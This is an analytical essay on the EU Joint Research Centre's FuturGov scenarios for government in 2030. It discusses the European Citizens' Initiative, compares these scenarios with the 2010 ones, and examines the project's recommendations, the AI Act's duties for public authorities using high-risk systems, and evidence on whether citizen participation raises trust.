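Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues use the European Citizens' Initiative as a real example of Over-Regulatocracy. Since 2012, citizens have been able to ask the Commission to propose a law if they collect a million signatures within a year and reach minimum numbers in at least seven member states. By 2019, organisers had many complaints, including that each country had its own form and data requirements and that campaigns could not keep signatories informed without their email addresses. The 2019 report concludes that the opportunity exists but is "almost impossible" to realise.

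A successful European Citizens' Initiative is still hard work, but it is no longer fair to call it "almost impossible". *15 years of the European Citizens' Initiative*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), explains that rules in force since 2020 let organisers choose when their 12 months begin. By February 2026, 14 initiatives had succeeded, with a total of 17.8 million signatures (European Citizens' Initiative Forum, 2026). The fourteenth, "Stop Destroying Videogames", collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required number in 24 countries (European Commission, 2026).

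Most problems now arise after organisers have collected the signatures. PISM counted 127 registered initiatives in March 2026. Twelve had received a formal reply from the Commission, and only two had led to concrete changes in EU law, one on drinking water and one on the transparency of food safety studies. *From Petition to Policy* (2026), an analysis of ten successful initiatives in the Swedish law journal *Europarättslig tidskrift*, points to weak legal consequences and the lack of binding duties on the institutions. According to The ECI Campaign's *ECI Day 2026* (2026), the organisers of two initiatives have complained to the European Ombudsman, and those of a third, "End the Cage Age", are taking legal action against the Commission.

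The Commission disagrees. Its spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the instrument lets citizens influence the EU's agenda and has produced results. The Commission had no plans for reform at the time, but an official review is due in 2027. The Commission has a point, because a million people are only about 0.2% of the EU's population, and a duty to pass whatever they ask for would be hard to defend. Slow follow-up is harder to excuse where the Commission has promised legislation, as it did on caged animals.

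Organisers of a citizens' initiative can take part and win, and still see little change. The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the EU's many consultation websites, which don't guarantee that any contribution will affect a decision. Neither scenario describes this problem well, because in Over-Regulatocracy complicated procedures keep people from taking part, while in Super Collaborative Government those who take part have influence.

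### The scenarios of 2010

The JRC had already published four scenarios of government in 2030 nine years before the FuturGov report. For the 2010 study, Misuraca and colleagues reviewed trends, discussed a draft with experts in Seville and consulted the public online. They built their scenarios by crossing two uncertainties. One is how open and transparent society will be. The other is the "integration of policy intelligence", meaning how far governments and others combine their data and use shared tools, such as simulations, to make policy. The result was four futures:

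| 2010 scenario | Openness | Integration | Closest 2019 scenario | A main difference in 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Governance | high | high | Super Collaborative Government | companies keep detailed profiles of citizens |
| Leviathan Governance | low | high | Over-Regulatocracy | a small elite rules, and services run smoothly |
| Privatised Governance | low | low | Private Algocracy | many rival companies with separate systems |
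| Self-Service Governance | high | low | DIY Democracy | most national governments have gone |

Self-Service Governance is very similar to DIY Democracy. In both, public services fail after the 2008 financial crisis and citizens run their own. Learners earn certificates that are hard to use in a job search, and voters can change their votes at any time. Open Governance and Super Collaborative Government share personalised services, constant online participation and citizens' control over their data.

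The scenarios in each of the other two pairs match only in who holds power. In Private Algocracy, two blocs of companies hold nearly all the data and automate decisions, so it belongs where Leviathan Governance is on the 2010 axes. In Over-Regulatocracy, public databases don't connect, which puts it closer to Privatised Governance.

Super Collaborative Government has much in common with Leviathan Governance, a dictatorship by a supposedly benevolent elite whose computers choose the best policy for the majority. Under Leviathan, citizens receive personal services without asking, which Misuraca and colleagues call "real-time governance". Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues use the same phrase for Super Collaborative Government, and also expect radically better services and objective decisions, as in the 2010 description of Leviathan. Super Collaborative Government differs in its safeguards of free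 participation, human judgement and citizens' control of their data, though the 2019 report leaves the last two largely unexplained.

The 2019 report cites the 2010 study and thanks Gianluca Misuraca, who led it, as a reviewer. Misuraca's slides from December 2019, *The future of Digital Transformation*, include both sets of scenarios. This does not prove that JRC staff took their plots from the earlier study, since anyone who asks whether citizens, companies or the state will hold power is likely to arrive at similar futures. But staff had the older scenarios to hand when they sorted the citizens' stories, and the shared wording suggests that they used them at least in discussing the results. The broad outlines were therefore not first discovered through the bottom-up method.

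Over-Regulatocracy is arguably the most original scenario. The experts of 2010 imagined a powerful state whose computers worked almost perfectly, and worried about its effect on freedom. None of their scenarios described a well-intentioned, well-funded state that still couldn't register a citizen to vote, though people who deal with public offices could easily have suggested one.

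## What the project recommended on automated decisions and trust

In three of the four scenarios, software makes or prepares many public decisions, but citizens trust the government in only one of those three. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues compare the scenarios in a long table, and four of its rows help to explain the difference:

| | DIY Democracy | Private Algocracy | Super Collaborative Government | Over-Regulatocracy |
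| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Government, under pressure from citizens' groups and the companies that help fund it | Digital companies, which own the data and the AI tools | Governments and citizens together, through online tools | Governments alone |
| Trust in government | Low beyond the local level | None | Full | Low |
| Privacy | Protected, but not an important issue | None | Full protection | Many laws guarantee it |
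| Accountability | High for local delegates, lower elsewhere | None | Full | High, but indifferent citizens don't notice it |

The three highly automated scenarios differ in who controls the software. Companies control it in Private Algocracy, the government controls it in Over-Regulatocracy, and citizens have little influence over it in either. They have more in Super Collaborative Government because they work out policy with officials. DIY Democracy relies less on automated decisions, but citizens have some control there too. They trust local government, where they can replace delegates at any time, more than the rest of government.

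Over-Regulatocracy is the most instructive scenario because trust is low despite strong privacy law and an accountable government. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues attribute this to citizens' fear that official information favours the government and their feeling that their voice doesn't count. More official information would hardly help, since people already doubt it. The government may also be accountable in ways that help citizens very little. Suppose software refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit. Auditors check the software every year and publish its error rate, and strict rules keep her data safe, but she still doesn't know why it refused her claim or who could correct the decision. An official with the time and authority to reverse it would probably do more for her trust than another privacy law.

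This is only a hypothesis, because the JRC team invented the scenarios' levels of trust. Super Collaborative Government also has a growing economy, shrinking inequality and no corruption, and any of these could make people trust it. The scenario's account of trust is also partly circular. Citizens give the government their data because they trust it, the data make better services possible, and better services increase trust. That could work in Sweden, where most people already trusted the national government in 2017, but it is hard to see how it would start in Spain, where few did.

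### The recommendations of March 2019

The first report ends with four recommendations:

- **Innovative strategies:** governments should encourage innovation, make better use of data (including data that citizens produce) and design services around the people who use them.
- **Design and foresight:** policy makers should use stories, prototypes and games to look at problems from unexpected angles and question their assumptions about the future.
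- **Engagement of citizens:** citizens and other groups should help design policies and carry them out, which would weaken vested interests and increase trust.
- **New literacies:** people should learn to think about possible futures, understand data and digital platforms, think critically and know how policy works.

None of these is a rule for automated decisions. They don't specify what software may decide, when an official must check the result or how a citizen can object. The omission is strange because Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues warn that in one scenario unprotected citizens might become "pawns" of digital companies.

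The report's literature review goes further than the recommendations. It argues that voluntary ethics codes, such as the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, are not enough because they lack democratic legitimacy and nobody can enforce them. It calls for clear regulation that authorities would enforce even against the largest digital companies. The argument comes from Paul Nemitz, then a senior adviser in the Commission's justice department. It is unclear why this didn't become a fifth recommendation. The JRC doesn't draft laws, but it could have advised the departments that do.

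The recommendation on literacies is the easiest to check. The report notes that some EU countries teach citizenship in schools and others don't, so someone could count again in five years how many do. The recommendation on engagement is harder to check, because a ministry can hold workshops and ignore what people say in them. The call for innovation is too vague to test, because almost any ministry could claim to have followed it by launching a new website.

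The EU Policy Lab recommended that governments make more use of design and foresight, which is the lab's own kind of work. The advice could still be right, but the evidence for it is mostly that participants and staff found the exercises useful. The project never compared policies made with foresight to similar policies made without it.

### The follow-up report of October 2019

The second report, *Policy implications and recommendations*, draws on interviews with 20 stakeholders. The European Commission dates it 1 October 2019, about seven months after the first. It contains more than 50 recommendations, but the exact number is uncertain because The Living Library's *Future Government 2030+*, which reproduces a Commission summary, gives both 57 and 54.

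The summary has one line for each of nine policy areas:

| Policy area | What the report recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Democracy and power | clear strategies for adopting open government in full |
| Participation | skilled officials and resources to include citizens in decisions |
| Political trust | new forms of participation to raise trust |
| Regulation | rules on technology that follow a discussion of values and fully respect fundamental rights |
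| Public and private sectors | closer cooperation, including with young social entrepreneurs |
| Public services | adaptable services and equal access to technology |
| Education | data literacy, critical thinking and reforms to suit the job market |
| Big data and AI | ethical use, a focus on public value and more efficient policy making |
| Public administration | regular review of officials' skills, foresight, modern recruitment and agile work |

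Most of the recommendations are for EU policy makers, although the summary says that local, regional or national governments might carry them out more effectively. In some areas only those governments can act, because the EU doesn't recruit staff for a Portuguese tax office or decide what Polish schools teach. The EU can offer money, training and advice, but if nothing changes, a national minister can say that the recommendation was meant for the EU.

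The recommendation on AI is the weakest of the relevant ones, because a council could buy software to assess benefit claims, publish a page of ethical principles and say that it had ensured "ethical use". In March the project had itself argued that such principles are not enough. The recommendation on regulation is firmer, because courts can examine whether a law respects fundamental rights. It also puts the discussion of values before the rules. This order is sensible in principle, but authorities would keep buying software in the meantime, and German police forces have since found that it takes a long time to replace a system they depend on.

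An outsider could check parts of the advice on public administration, such as whether a ministry has reviewed its officials' skills or trained any of them in foresight. A survey could show whether political trust had risen, but not whether the new forms of participation were the reason. The full recommendations may be more specific than these one-line summaries. Even so, the advice to act on more than 50 of them as one "integrated package" is not much help to a government that can fund only a few.

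### What the AI Act requires of public authorities

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is far more specific. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that helps decide who is entitled to public benefits, and places several duties on the authorities that use such software.

In the housing benefit example, the council would have to assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover which groups the system affects, what harm it could do them and what the council will do if that harm occurs. The council must also register its use of the system in an EU database, have trained staff with the necessary authority oversee it, and keep its automatic records for at least six months. It must tell the woman that it uses AI in decisions about her, and if the decision significantly harms her, she can ask for an explanation of the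 part the system played.

People can check whether a council has done these things. A journalist can look for the entry in the database, and the woman knows whether she received an explanation. But police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the database that the public can't see, and an impact assessment may be only a formality.

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, ten months before the first FuturGov report, had already restricted decisions made entirely by software. National law can permit exceptions if it includes safeguards. The restriction is also weak in practice, because an official who approves 200 recommendations a day is formally involved in each one, however briefly they consider it. The AI Act's requirement for competent oversight is meant to address this, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each case.

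The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties for high-risk systems described above start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, so citizens could still be dealing with non-compliant software in the year the four scenarios are set.

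The argument about timing is part of an older dispute over how to balance managing risks against encouraging innovation. A policy brief on digital government by the Joint Research Centre (2020) describes the competing positions and reports concern that Europe lags behind the United States and China in turning research into commercial products. The FuturGov recommendations of March 2019 call for both innovation and protection but don't discuss what to do when the two conflict. A rights assessment takes staff time, so a small town may decide to keep its paper forms instead. Whether that is a loss depends on how well the software works.

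The AI Act requires much less public participation than the project recommended. Its preamble suggests that authorities could involve representatives of the affected groups in the impact assessment, but they don't have to. A council could meet every duty under the Act without asking tenants whether software should assess housing claims at all. It would then have much the same problem as the government in the Over-Regulatocracy scenario.

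### Did the project influence law or policy?

There is no good evidence that the project influenced the AI Act or any other law or policy. The EU Policy Lab published its own account in January 2023, more than three years after the work ended. In it, the Lab mentions the two reports, exhibitions of the students' work in Brussels and Luxembourg, and the game, which other organisations may adapt. On influence, it says only that the students' work "could influence thinking" about how government might need to change. The Lab would probably have mentioned a law that the project had helped to shape.

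The project could have influenced the AI Act. DG CNECT, which had asked for the study, later led the Commission's work on the act, and some of its staff had reviewed the scenarios. But some people in the Commission were calling for enforceable rules before the project did, as Nemitz's work shows. Ursula von der Leyen also promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president and before the follow-up report came out. The project and the law could easily resemble each other because both drew on the same debate.

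The JRC made at least some later use of the scenarios. Misuraca, who worked in its Digital Economy Unit, presented them in December 2019 as part of the centre's relevant research. He called open government "the new normal" but thought the battle for it was only half over. The project also led to academic work. Kimbell and Vesnić-Alujević's 2020 essay introduced a special issue of the journal *Policy Design and Practice* on the future of government.

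Later JRC projects used some of the recommended methods, though they may not have got them from FuturGov. For DigiGov, a study of how digital technology is changing government, the Joint Research Centre (2020) held a workshop in Ispra, a policy lab in Seville and an online foresight workshop to check its results and develop ideas for research and policy. The participants were recognised experts and representatives of important stakeholders rather than ordinary citizens, so DigiGov was closer to the recommendation on foresight than to the one on engagement.

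The JRC has also produced more practical guidance, including *Road to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Manzoni, Medaglia and colleagues, 2022), a handbook on introducing AI for policy makers and public administrations. The EU Policy Lab's 2026 training in future-oriented policymaking fits the follow-up report's advice to develop foresight in public administration, which is the recommendation the lab could most easily carry out itself.

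### Does participation raise trust?

Both sets of recommendations are based on the assumption that people will trust government more if they take part in it. Trust levels in the six workshop countries seem to support this. In Malta and Sweden, where citizens play a strong part in making policy, more than half of people trusted the national government. In Austria, Poland and Spain, where participation is weak, an average of about 31% did.

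The OECD found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in its 2023 Trust Survey, which covered 30 countries. Among people who felt they had a say in what the government does, 69% trusted their national government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had no say.

This is a very large gap, but it doesn't show that participation causes trust. The survey measured whether people felt they had a say, and someone who already trusts the government is more likely to feel that way. Trust can also lead to participation. The 2019 report cites research linking higher trust to more participation through official channels, and other work finding that distrustful people don't want to get more involved.

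Good government could also produce both trust and participation. Vesnic-Alujevic and colleagues observe that trust is highest in the Nordic countries, which have little corruption and a long democratic tradition, and lowest in southern and eastern Europe, where corruption is more common. A Swede may trust the tax office because it is honest and quick, and join a consultation because she expects officials to read her answer. If so, holding similar consultations in a country with a slow and corrupt tax office would do little for trust.

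People can have high trust in government without participating much in it. A footnote in the 2019 report cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, a commercial survey, in which trust in government had reached 84% in China. Some respondents may have been guarded with interviewers, but high trust still doesn't prove that a government is democratic, which makes trust a doubtful goal in itself. A council that persuades people to trust faulty benefit software makes them worse off, because fewer of them will challenge the software's mistakes.

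The evidence is better for small groups. The 2019 report cites research by James Fishkin and Robert Luskin in which people who discussed politics face to face came to trust elected officials more. But those people had spent hours with good information and a moderator, and even a well-run citizens' assembly can offer that to only a tiny share of the population.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation because researchers decide at random who gets to take part. Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local development projects. Some chose by a direct vote and others through the usual meetings of representatives. Villagers who had voted were much more satisfied, even though the two methods led to fairly similar projects. Olken measured satisfaction rather than trust in government, and the setting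 was very different from an EU ministry. Still, this is good evidence that taking part can change how people feel about a decision even when it hardly changes the outcome.

The villagers' votes also decided something, which most consultations don't. EnTrust (2024), a policy paper from a research project on trust in government, recommends giving all forms of citizen engagement room for "effective influence". It includes social movements among these because political institutions tend to prefer working with more structured groups such as NGOs. The recommendation doesn't prove an effect on trust, but it is more precise than the FuturGov reports' calls for dialogue and co-creation. Participation without influence may backfire, as the legal action by the organisers of "End the Cage Age" suggests.

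The project did not test whether people trust an automated system more when they have influence over it, though an experiment would be feasible. It could involve 40 towns that plan to introduce the same benefit software. In 20 of them, chosen at random, residents would decide which claims the software may handle and when an official must step in, and the council would decide in the rest. Surveys before the introduction and a year after it would show whether trust had changed more in the first group, and records of appeals would show whether the software had deserved that trust.
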